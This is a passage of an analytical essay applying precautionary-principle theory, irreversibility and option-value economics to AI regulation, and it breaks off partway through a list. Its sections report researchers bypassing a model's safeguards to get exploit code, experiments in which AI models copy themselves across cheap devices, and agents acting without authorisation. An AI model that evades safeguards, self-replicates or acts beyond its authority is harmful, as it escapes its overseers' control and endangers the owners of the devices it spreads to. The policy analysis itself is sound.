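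On Steel's description, the cautious option must also assure people of avoiding the catastrophe with minimal sacrifice. A testing duty requires fairly little sacrifice but gives no such assurance, because tests miss some dangers and developers in other countries may not perform them. An enforced worldwide halt to frontier development would give more assurance but require far more sacrifice. It is therefore difficult to meet both requirements for AI as a whole.

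A narrower rule comes closer. Once tests show that a model substantially helps people make pathogens, the government could forbid the company to publish the weights but still let it offer the model on its own servers. Most users would keep most of the benefits, and one route to a catastrophe would become harder.

Steel objects that cases meeting Gardiner's conditions are easy. Many decision rules recommend a measure that costs almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so their agreement doesn't help us decide what to do when the measure costs more. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases. Steel's objection is fair, although a principle that covers only easy cases is still useful if governments neglect those cases.

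### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel keeps the weak version as a constraint on how governments decide: uncertainty must not block or endlessly delay protection against serious threats. He then adds two requirements for the measures themselves. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle which recommends a measure must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the measures that pass this test. For the hypothetical release, the procedure could run as follows:

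1. The government sets a safety target, for example that no released model should substantially help a small group start an epidemic.
2. It picks the least demanding evidence standard that does not also condemn the remedy. A plausible story is too little, because one can also tell a plausible story in which restrictions on AI leave scientists without a vaccine when they need it. A controlled test that shows substantial help might be enough, if no comparable evidence supports the vaccine story.
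3. It identifies measures that would meet the target, such as filters on a hosted model, a prohibition on publishing the weights, or a complete ban.
4. It adopts the cheapest. If filters on a hosted model are enough, it may not ban the model.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was too inconclusive to meet this evidence standard, though a trial with newer models might meet it. Randall adds that the more a remedy is likely to reveal about the danger, the less evidence a government should need before adopting it, which favours mandatory testing.

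The procedure gives a less definite answer about loss of control. If a plausible argument is enough evidence for regulation, critics can respond with a plausible argument that a country which restricts its careful developers lets careless ones take the lead. If only a direct demonstration is enough, the government may be unable to act until it is too late, which Steel's constraint forbids. The government would need a standard in between. Supporters of regulation could then point to agents that have already acted without authorisation, and opponents could point to the visible competition between developers. These are similar kinds of evidence, but the two sides could still disagree about which was stronger.

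The results of these tests also depend on the safety target. If the target is to prevent epidemics, a rule that costs $95 billion but causes no epidemic passes the consistency test, and it also passes the efficiency test if nothing cheaper meets the target. Steel's requirements remove the contradiction that Sunstein found, but a government still has to decide how much safety is worth paying for.

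### Peterson's argument from rational choice

The philosopher Martin Peterson claimed in 2006 to have proved that every serious version of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Strict precaution violates a condition that decision theorists call *continuity*. It says, roughly, that if a gain is worth having, some chance of disaster is small enough to accept for it. For example, a person who drives to a pharmacy accepts a tiny chance of a fatal crash. Kaivanto explains that the stronger versions of the principle violate continuity because they treat safety as a protected value, which people may not trade against anything else.

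A rule that Peterson formulated in 2003 illustrates how precaution can exclude both an action and a ban on it. The rule removes every option with any chance of an outcome below some fixed level. If that level is just above human extinction, the rule removes both releasing powerful AI models and banning them. Release has some chance of leading to extinction, but so does a ban, since AI might have helped to stop a natural pandemic that nothing else could stop.

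Randall answers that Peterson's 2006 proof assumes too much knowledge. The proof requires a complete list of outcomes, a complete ranking of them and at least their relative likelihoods, but the principle is meant for cases where people lack these things. This answer only partly works for AI, because people can compare some likelihoods even though they can't list every outcome of releasing a model. For example, terrorists are more likely to obtain a working copy if the company publishes the weights. Where people can make such comparisons, they should be prepared to trade a little safety for a large enough gain.

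Others answer that the principle is a guideline for officials to interpret case by case, and that Peterson mistakes it for a strict decision rule. This avoids the contradiction, but then the principle alone cannot determine what officials should choose.

Precaution can also follow from a decision rule that allows trade-offs. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) separates the circumstances people can describe from a remainder of surprises they cannot. The decision-maker gives the remainder a weight, *μ*, and sets a lower bound, *δ*, on how much better the safer option would do there. Under one of the rules the paper considers, she should choose the safer option if *μ* × *δ* exceeds the weighted advantage of the riskier option in the circumstances she can describe.

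Suppose *μ* is 0.1 and *δ* is 500, so their product is 50. The decision-maker chooses the safer option if the riskier one is ahead by 40 in the known circumstances, but takes the risk if it is ahead by 60. Precaution need not be irrational on this account, because a large enough benefit can outweigh it. But somebody has to supply *δ*, a limit on the effects of events that nobody has described. For AI, that number would be very hard to defend, especially since some of the surprises may be good.

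### The innovation principle

Opponents of precautionary rules often propose an *innovation principle* to balance or replace them. Since 2013, a group of industrial companies in the European Union has promoted one under which officials considering a regulation should fully assess and address its effect on innovation. In 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the American think tank ITIF urged policymakers to reject the precautionary principle for AI, arguing that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits.

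Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both ask a government to account for the losses from two possible mistakes, blocking a harmless technology and allowing a harmful one. In his model, the government should block a technology if the expected loss from wrongly blocking it is small enough relative to the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If that ratio is large enough, the government should allow the technology, and in between, it should wait and monitor. The boundaries depend partly on how well current science can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones.

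In the $10 billion example, a needless rule wastes the $10 billion, and failing to make a needed rule forgoes a net saving of $90 billion. If the probability of harm is 20%, the expected costs of these two errors are $8 billion (0.8 × 10) and $18 billion (0.2 × 90), a ratio of about 0.44. If it is 5%, they are $9.5 billion and $4.5 billion, a ratio of about 2.1. When science cannot distinguish harmful from harmless at all, Kaivanto's middle range disappears, and the government should intervene if the ratio is below 1 and hold back if it is above 1. In this example the ratio is 1 when the probability of harm is 10%, the same break-even point as before.

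The strong forms conflict because one side won't give up any safety and the other won't give up any innovation. Kaivanto considers Castro and McLaughlin's position a strong form.

Regulators can learn more about the costs through *sandboxes*, supervised trials of limited length and scale. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes are ill-suited to *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, because nobody can credibly identify the costs of a mistake across all their uses. The two principles may be compatible in theory, but the government lacks the cost estimates it would need to apply them together to frontier models, the foundation models people fear most.

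### Does international law require states to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate the threat of human extinction from AI. They hold that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and covers public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment. In their view, the warnings of many AI experts are enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage, so states cannot use scientific disagreement to justify delay. They add that the human right to life obliges states to protect people from this threat.

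Several rulings support parts of this argument. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' general duty of care and applied that duty wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 the tribunal advised that states must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases even without scientific certainty. The European Court of Human Rights invoked the principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to seriously assess industrial risks and to inform the public.

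These cases concerned pollution and other environmental dangers, and legal rulings give less support to the wider claim. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found that lawyers were still debating whether it was a principle of general international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof under the treaty it was considering.

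Druzin and colleagues concede that the principle's exact meaning is unclear and that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. They still favour reversing it for AI, and would keep products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. This standard is close to a demand for complete certainty, which no developer could meet.

International law more clearly permits states to take precautions than requires them to. In a 2001 ruling on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted dangerous AI could use the same reasoning to defend itself against a trade complaint, although the precautionary principle would not release it from its treaty obligations.

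Even if states have a duty to act, it may not require much. In the 2001 *MOX Plant* case, which concerned a British nuclear fuel plant, the Law of the Sea tribunal held that prudence and caution required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. A state might satisfy a similar duty on AI by sharing test results and incident reports and agreeing on a joint response, without licensing or banning any model.

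## What about AI can and cannot be undone?

The Rio Declaration refers to "serious or irreversible damage" without defining "irreversible". In the debate about AI, the word can apply to a model on a company's servers, a file that thousands of people have downloaded, knowledge of how to do something dangerous, or an organisation's reliance on AI. Some of these are much easier to undo than others.

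### Two senses of irreversible

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes two ideas of irreversible harm. The first, from environmental economics, is the loss of a later choice. A government that lets a company clear an ancient forest cannot decide afterwards to preserve it. The second, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something unique that people don't value in the way they value money, such as a species of tiger. Sunstein calls such losses incommensurable but not infinitely valuable, so a government may still weigh them against other things.

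An AI release can be irreversible in the first sense without causing a loss of the second kind. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the choice of keeping the model on its own servers, even if nobody ever misuses a copy. A reversible deployment can also cause irreversible harm. If someone uses a hosted model to plan a murder, the company can withdraw the model the next day, but it can't undo the death.

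Both senses need a threshold, because every act is irreversible in a trivial way. A couple who spend July in Greece can't spend that July elsewhere. Sunstein also points out that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet no special principle is needed to prevent it. He would require the change to be for the worse and large enough to matter. He also doubts that there is a clear line between the reversible and the irreversible, since people can restore many damaged places if they spend enough. Sunstein (2018), *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what people can do is not enough.

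How quickly a company must be able to withdraw an AI model depends largely on how quickly the damage builds up. An hour is fast enough if the danger is that students gradually stop learning to write, but too slow if attackers are using the model to shut down hospitals.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

Developers often withdraw hosted models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including the popular GPT-4o. Willison noted that consumers lost the older models without a notice period, as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and that their old conversations opened in the new model. The change caused widespread confusion and disrupted people's work, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. After subscribers complained, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o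 back. OpenAI could do so because it still had the weights, and by 12 August all paying users had the model again.

OpenAI gave more warning the second time, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said some subscribers had previously needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

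On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On the evening of 12 June the United States government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models online. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

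Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If so, the suspension did little to limit what the public could do, though the claim comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale.

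The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had reached an agreement with the Commerce Department that included new safeguards. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Users therefore still faced some disruption after the suspension ended.

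The harm done by the 18-day suspension is harder to estimate. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, describes European companies that had built American AI into their daily operations and had no ready alternative, no warning and no way to appeal. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so few of these companies can have depended on Fable 5. The suspension alarmed them mainly because it showed that Washington could cut them off from other models too. Withdrawing a model that businesses had relied on for three years would probably do far more harm, as Collingridge's account of entrenchment suggests.

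Withdrawing a model stops new requests but does not undo what people have already done with it. Anyone who used Fable 5 to find a vulnerability in those three days still knew about it after the model was withdrawn. Withdrawal also depends on someone noticing a problem, and Anthropic took about three months to recognise some of its models' intrusions into other organisations. If a thief copies a hosted model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw it.

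### Recalling published weights

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Each download is a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer, and people can pass copies on, so nobody has a full list of who holds them. The developer can delete the files from its website, ask Hugging Face to stop hosting them and withdraw the licence. These steps would deter most companies, which worry about lawsuits and their reputations, but a criminal with a copy could ignore them.

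A developer can publish a safer version of a model, but this helps less than an ordinary software update. Most people want a flaw in their web browser fixed because it endangers them, while someone who wants to misuse a model prefers the version without the fix.

The danger from published weights can change after release. It may fall as defenders fix the weaknesses a model can find, but it may also rise because people can connect an old model to better tools or retrain it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

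If a government withdraws a hosted model, it keeps a dangerous ability from the public only until an open-weight model has the same ability. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months. AISI puts the gap at four to seven months on hacking tasks. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, about 15% of a four-month gap.

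Defenders can use those months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent model, which is why Anthropic gave its partners early access to Mythos 5. The gap would probably grow if DeepSeek and others withheld their strongest models, and it would disappear immediately if someone stole a frontier model and published it. A general estimate of the gap may also be wrong for a particular ability, such as help with biology.

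### Withdrawing knowledge

Nobody can make people forget a dangerous method, but defenders can sometimes make it useless. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix for the most important flaw the tools exploited a month earlier, but the fix protected only computers that had it installed, and many organisations had not installed it. The WannaCry worm used the flaw to spread around the world in May, and another worm, NotPetya, used it again in June. The research group GovAI estimates in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

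Knowledge of how to make a pathogen is harder to defend against than knowledge of a software flaw, which a downloaded patch can fix. A vaccine may take months or years to develop and produce, if scientists can make one at all.

Knowing how to train a frontier model is less dangerous on its own, because training also takes many specialised chips and a lot of money. A government that cannot suppress the knowledge can still restrict the chips. Restrictions have worked less well on methods that need only ordinary computers. Birchall mentions that the US government restricted public-key cryptography (a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key) in the 1970s, but web browsers everywhere now use it.

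Research into a danger can spread knowledge of how to cause it. Researchers who show that an AI model can copy itself across cheap devices may help people defend those devices, but they also tell attackers that the attempt is worth making.

### Reversing dependence on AI

An organisation can stop depending on AI, but doing so may take a long time. A school that uses AI to mark essays can cancel its subscription in an afternoon. But if it has cut its staff, and its newer teachers have never learned to mark, it must hire and train people before teachers can take over the marking again. A company that has bought equipment for AI has a similar problem, because it can usually resell the equipment only at a loss. Economists call the money it can't recover a *sunk cost*.

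The evidence about dependence on AI mostly concerns suppliers rather than lost skills. Birchall cites estimates from the European Commission and Parliament that the European Union relies on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products and infrastructure. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told her magazine that businesses should reduce their critical dependencies while alternatives mature, because complete independence would cost too much. In research by CUDO Compute, which sells cloud computing, 43% of organisations said cost and performance mattered more than keeping their AI under national control. These figures suggest that companies would be slow to leave American suppliers. They are little help in estimating how long a company would take to learn to work without AI, since one that switched to a French model would depend on AI as much as before.

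OpenAI's two attempts to retire GPT-4o offer a little direct evidence. In August 2025 the company removed the model and had to restore it within days. By the following February only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure may understate demand among subscribers, because it may count free users, who could not select the model. Even 0.1% of 100 million users would be 100,000 people, and The Decoder reports that some had grown attached to the model's people-pleasing style. Still, most users had apparently switched to other models within six months.

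They could move to newer models that did most of the same work. If a government withdrew AI from schools or hospitals altogether, the main substitute would be human labour, and the change could take as long as hiring and training people. For those who had grown attached to GPT-4o, a newer model may not have been a substitute at all. Their loss resembles Sunstein's second sense on a small scale, although OpenAI could undo it for as long as it kept the weights.

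### AI that spreads by itself

A self-spreading AI program could combine the problems of published weights with those of a computer worm. It would carry a model's weights to each device it infected and use that device's computing power to run the model and attack others. In the October 2026 report on AI worms, Anthropic's researchers warned that such a program would have "no centralized point to shut off" and advised people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

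The experiments behind this warning tested several parts of the process. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes two of them:

- Researchers connected 15 cheap Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a single model with 25 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) across all of them.
- A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, managed to get itself running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware.

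The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process of copying themselves, but on a simplified network from which researchers had removed some security measures. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but not reliably complete the process. Anthropic projected that models of this size would be able to do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Anthropic did not demonstrate copying through commercial data centres.

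Other research partly supports this. An earlier AISI study found that the five frontier models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many component tasks. A more recent worm from the research group CleverHans Lab chooses a different attack for each target, so fixing a single flaw would not stop it. The researchers ran it in an isolated laboratory with no internet connection, according to Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*. None of these tests showed an AI program spreading by itself across the public internet while people tried to stop it.

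Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found Anthropic's results unsurprising but cautioned that nobody had independently verified them. In NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices*, he says the larger threat at present comes from human attackers who use AI. A cybersecurity expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argues that a model as powerful as Mythos cannot feasibly copy itself because it needs too many resources. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also attract attention. This objection is weaker for small models on home devices, which few owners monitor, although even a small model would leave several gigabytes of files on each device it copied itself to.

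Without a central switch, such a worm would be hard to stop, but it could still die out. A worm grows only if each infected device infects, on average, more than one other device before somebody cleans or disconnects it. Suppose an infected TV box infects another every four days (an invented figure). If boxes stay infected for 20 days, each infects five others and the worm spreads. If owners and internet providers cut this to three days, each infects 0.75 others on average and the worm dies out. Anthropic expects an AI worm to need days to copy itself, which would give defenders some time.

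It is uncertain whether they would use that time well. Anthropic used Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, as the basis for its estimate of how far a worm could spread. Replacing two million devices at $55 each would cost $110 million, much less than the damage from WannaCry. Finding the devices and persuading their owners to give them up would be much harder, and any that defenders missed could start the spread again. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because its makers had accidentally included a kill switch. GovAI estimates that a worst-case version of WannaCry or NotPetya could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

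Anthropic also describes a kind of AI worm that would use stolen accounts to send requests to a commercial AI service instead of carrying its own model. The service's provider could shut the worm down by closing those accounts, if it could tell them apart from ordinary customers' accounts.

### Which deployments are irreversible?

Deploying an AI model is irreversible once its weights are published, but a hosted model that few people depend on can, at least for now, be withdrawn. A hosted deployment can become harder to reverse as organisations reorganise their work around it or as open-weight models acquire the same abilities. The table compares what it would take to undo each kind of change.

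| What someone wants to undo | Who can undo it | How fast | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release of a hosted model | The developer, or a government with power over the developer | Within hours | Interrupted work and lost sales, which grow as more people depend on the model |
| The publication of weights | Nobody; websites and courts can only make copies harder to get | Never completely | No payment would recover every copy |
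| The spread of a dangerous method | Nobody; defenders can sometimes make the method useless | Never; a repair may take anything from days to years to reach everyone | Repairing or protecting every vulnerable target, where a repair exists |
| Dependence on AI | The people and organisations that depend on it | Months if a close substitute exists, and probably years if not | Hiring, retraining and replacing systems |

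## Does irreversibility favour acting early or waiting?

A government that can't undo a choice and expects to know more soon has a reason to wait before choosing. Economists first worked this out for land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered natural areas that a government could develop now or preserve and perhaps develop later, where development can't be undone. If people will soon know more about what an area is worth, preserving it for now has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses, because that analysis treats the choice as one the government must make today. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

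This extra value is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

### A release that lasts two periods

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that people will use for two periods. If the model is benign, society gains $10 billion in each period. If it is harmful, society loses $20 billion in each. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful. Money in the second period counts the same as money in the first. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the model is harmful, even if the company has not released it (in practice, some harms are discovered only through use).

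| Choice | If benign (70%) | If harmful (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 20 | −40 | 2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if benign | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Release now, withdraw after one period if harmful | 20 | −20 | 8 |
| Obey a ban that nobody can ever lift | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 7 if the official learns in the meantime whether the model is harmful, and 1 if not. Releasing now is worth 2, so an official who ignored the possibility of learning would approve the release. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with and without learning, 7 − 1 = 6. All of it comes from the 30% chance of discovering that the model is harmful and avoiding a loss of 20.

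Irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. If the chance of harm were 10%, irreversible release would be worth 14 and waiting 9, so the company should release at once. Waiting becomes better when the chance of harm passes 20%. Under the ordinary calculation, release is worthwhile until the chance reaches 33%, so the option-value argument changes the decision about whether to release now only when the chance is between 20% and 33%.

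Waiting is still better if the government might learn nothing in the first period and would then allow the release anyway, as long as the chance of learning the truth is above one in six. That threshold is low, but research can fall short of it, as the inconclusive trial by Hong and colleagues did.

If the developer can withdraw a harmful model after one period, as it usually can with a hosted one, immediate release is worth 8 and is better than waiting. Society gains an expected 7 from having a benign model one period sooner and loses an expected 6 from one period of a harmful model. This assumes that the harm stops when the developer withdraws the model, but an epidemic would continue.

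Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turns the argument into advice for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and they don't know how large or how likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, and he has a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. Keeping the option open by waiting means that people give up some benefits in the meantime. In the example, waiting is worth 7 and irreversible release is worth 2, so a government should give up at most a further 5 for the chance to wait. A company can also get an option without delay by keeping its model on its own servers, and in the example that option is worth more than waiting.

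### Rules that outlast their reason

The case for waiting depends on the government lifting the rule if the model turns out to be benign. If nobody can ever lift it, the rule is worth nothing, and even irreversible release is better. So a government that worries about irreversible releases should also worry about whether it can lift its rules later.

Companies may spend money they can't recover on testing facilities and compliance staff. Some firms close, and others never start. Firms that have already paid to comply may also want the rule to stay, since it keeps out competitors that haven't.

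The example can include both kinds of irreversibility. Let *L* be the chance that the government lifts the rule once the model proves benign, and *W* the chance that the developer can withdraw the model once it proves harmful. The rule is then worth 7*L*, and immediate release is worth 2 + 6*W*. The rule is better when

7*L* > 2 + 6*W*.

For published weights, *W* is zero, and the rule is better if *L* is above 2/7, or about 29%. If the developer has an even chance of withdrawing the model, *L* must be above 71%. If *W* is above 83%, immediate release is better even if the government is certain to lift the rule. Compliance costs raise the required *L*. If firms had to spend an unrecoverable 5 to comply, waiting would have no advantage over irreversible release even with *L* at 100%.

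The government gains from waiting only if it lifts the rule when the evidence is reassuring and keeps it when the evidence is bad. An expiry date alone doesn't ensure this. If the rule lapses after one period whatever the tests find, and the company then publishes the weights, waiting is worth only 1, less than releasing at once.

### How the two irreversibilities pull against each other

Environmental economists have studied this tension in more realistic models. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that a policy has both sunk costs, such as equipment that firms must buy, and "sunk benefits" from preventing permanent damage. The sunk costs are a reason to adopt the policy later than under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the sunk benefits are a reason to adopt it earlier.

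In Pindyck's main example, a government can end the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year at a cost of $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Each ton already in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the pollutant decays annually. The damage per ton changes unpredictably, with a volatility of 20% a year. At a discount rate of 4%, the policy's expected benefits are worth $2.5 billion. Under an ordinary analysis, the government would therefore adopt it at once, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. Pindyck finds that the government should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton, because the option of adopting the policy later is worth more, at $0.78 billion.

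The ordinary threshold in this example is $16 a ton. To allow for uncertainty, Pindyck multiplies it by *γ* / (*γ* − 1). When the damage has no upward or downward trend,

*γ* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r* / *σ*²),

where *r* is the discount rate and *σ* is the volatility. With *r* = 0.04 and *σ* = 0.2, *γ* is 2 and the threshold doubles. If the volatility is 40%, the threshold rises to about $60.

In all of Pindyck's models, more uncertainty means a later policy, because adopting the policy commits society to all its costs at once, while waiting another month adds only a month's pollution. Many supporters of precaution would expect the opposite. Permanent damage shortens the delay. In a version where the amount of pollution, rather than the damage per ton, is uncertain, the government should act when pollution reaches about 6.7 million tons if the pollutant never decays, but about 13 million if 2% decays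 each year.

Pindyck also considered a government that could tighten its policy gradually. Without uncertainty, the best policy was to cut emissions immediately from 300,000 tons a year to about 70,000. As uncertainty increased, the best initial cut became smaller.

Publishing a model's weights reverses the asymmetry behind these results. Publication is the only step with lasting consequences, and delaying it by a month loses only a month's use, provided the government can lift the restriction. Pindyck's reasoning applies better to harms that build up slowly and rules that require heavy investment, such as a law making every hospital keep enough staff to work without AI.

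Pindyck's model also gives the government time to react, because the damage moves in small steps and officials can watch it climb from $20 to $32 a ton before they act. An AI-assisted epidemic might come without warning. Pindyck mentions a model closer to this case, by Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher, in which a catastrophe strikes at a random moment and permanently reduces everyone's welfare to zero. He says this kind of uncertainty has very little effect beyond raising the effective discount rate. If people learn nothing about a catastrophe until it strikes, waiting gives them no information to weigh against the danger.

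Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same tension in pollution control. A society that expects to learn more may want to pollute less now, in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. Pindyck summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which faster learning calls for lower emissions today if controls have no sunk cost, but can call for either higher or lower emissions if part of the cost is sunk.

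Governments can reduce the conflict by choosing rules with small sunk costs. Kolstad's other 1996 paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. Similarly, a temporary requirement for AI developers to use existing test laboratories would be easier to abandon than a licensing system that required every developer to build its own.

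### Are technology rules hard to repeal?

*L*, the chance that the government lifts a rule it no longer needs, is an empirical matter, and Pindyck doesn't measure it. He argues that governments are unlikely to revise environmental rules often, because agreeing on a major new policy is politically difficult. But he calls it extreme to assume that they could never revise them, and concedes that treating every cost of a policy as sunk "may be extreme" too.

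Past regulations have varied in how quickly they were loosened. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, and the ban was still in force in 2025, when President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal it. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so it also covered aircraft designed to be quieter. By contrast, the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for gene-splicing research in 1976 and had relaxed them considerably by the early 1980s.

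Some early AI rules have also proved easy to loosen. The American government lifted its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 after 18 days, and the European Union postponed some duties in its AI Act before they took effect.

A few well-known cases can't give a reliable estimate of *L*. The rules in these cases were also loosened for different reasons. A government that relaxes a rule because experiments have gone safely is doing what the option-value argument requires. One that gives way to lobbying, or finds that companies aren't ready, may lift a rule against a harmful model. Easy repeal therefore supports the case for early rules only when the repeal follows evidence about the harm.

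### When better information calls for less caution

In the two-period release, people who are about to learn more should hold back until they do, but this isn't true in general. The economist Larry Epstein published a condition for it to hold in 1980, and *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) restates it.

Epstein's condition concerns how a little more exposure today would affect future welfare, and how that effect varies with what people later believe about the danger. Better information spreads those beliefs out, for example by moving the probability of harm from 30% to either 0 or 100%. If the marginal value of exposure is a concave function of the probabilities, this spreading makes extra exposure today less attractive on average, and people should accept less of it. If the function is convex, they should accept more. In the two-period example,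 learning lowers the advantage of releasing now over waiting from 1 to −5, so it favours caution.

Gollier and colleagues apply the condition to a product that may be toxic, where the damage depends on how much people use over two periods. People choose how much to use now, scientists then report on the danger, and people choose how much to use later. The prospect of the report affects today's choice in two ways:

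- People expect to make a better choice later, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to sacrifice now.
- Their future use will depend on the news, which makes the future more variable. Prudent people prepare for that by using less now.

The second effect is stronger if people's *prudence*, which measures their wish to save against a risky future, is more than twice their *risk aversion*. If *v* is the utility they get from consumption, the condition is

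−*v*‴ / *v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″ / *v*′).

This is the exact condition when the risk is small or when the damage can take only two values. For other risks, the effect can be in either direction unless *v* belongs to a particular family of functions.

For the power utility functions economists often use, the condition holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Someone with such a coefficient would accept a coin toss that either doubled or halved her consumption. Many people would refuse that bet. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of the coefficient range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail.

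They then add irreversibility by assuming that what has built up can shrink only through natural decay. In a numerical example with a coefficient of 0.5, the prospect of good information reduces present use from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when the build-up is irreversible. With a coefficient of 2, the two effects conflict, and a little more information can either raise or lower present use. Gollier and colleagues also cite work by Alistair and David Ulph on global warming, in which irreversibility can justify higher emissions today. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to early caution, concluding that irreversibility favours flexibility more widely than economists generally recognise, though not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

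Deciding whether to publish a model's weights is simpler than deciding how much of a chemical to use. Nobody can adjust the release afterwards, so later information is mainly useful to a company that has waited, whatever its attitude to risk. But people can also use that information to defend themselves against a model that is already public, by learning which software to repair or which vaccine to develop. The company's delay achieves less when those defences work well.

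Gollier and colleagues' results matter more when people choose an amount, such as how many hospitals should use AI for diagnosis before anyone knows how it affects doctors' skills. In that case, the prospect of better evidence isn't by itself a reason for a government to go more slowly.

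## How fast should AI spread while its harms are still being learned?

Suppose a government lets some hospitals use AI for diagnosis before anyone knows how it affects doctors' skills. It then has to decide how soon to let other hospitals use it. Some economists who have modelled this kind of decision recommend spreading AI so gradually that it would take decades to reach every industry, while others find that a possible harm can be a reason to use AI sooner. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

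### If time brings the evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. At some point, the new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. The sectors using it then suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm their pupils.

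Three numbers describe the danger:

- *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming at all. It starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the economists also count lesser disasters.
- *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming. At 0.05, it takes 20 years on average.
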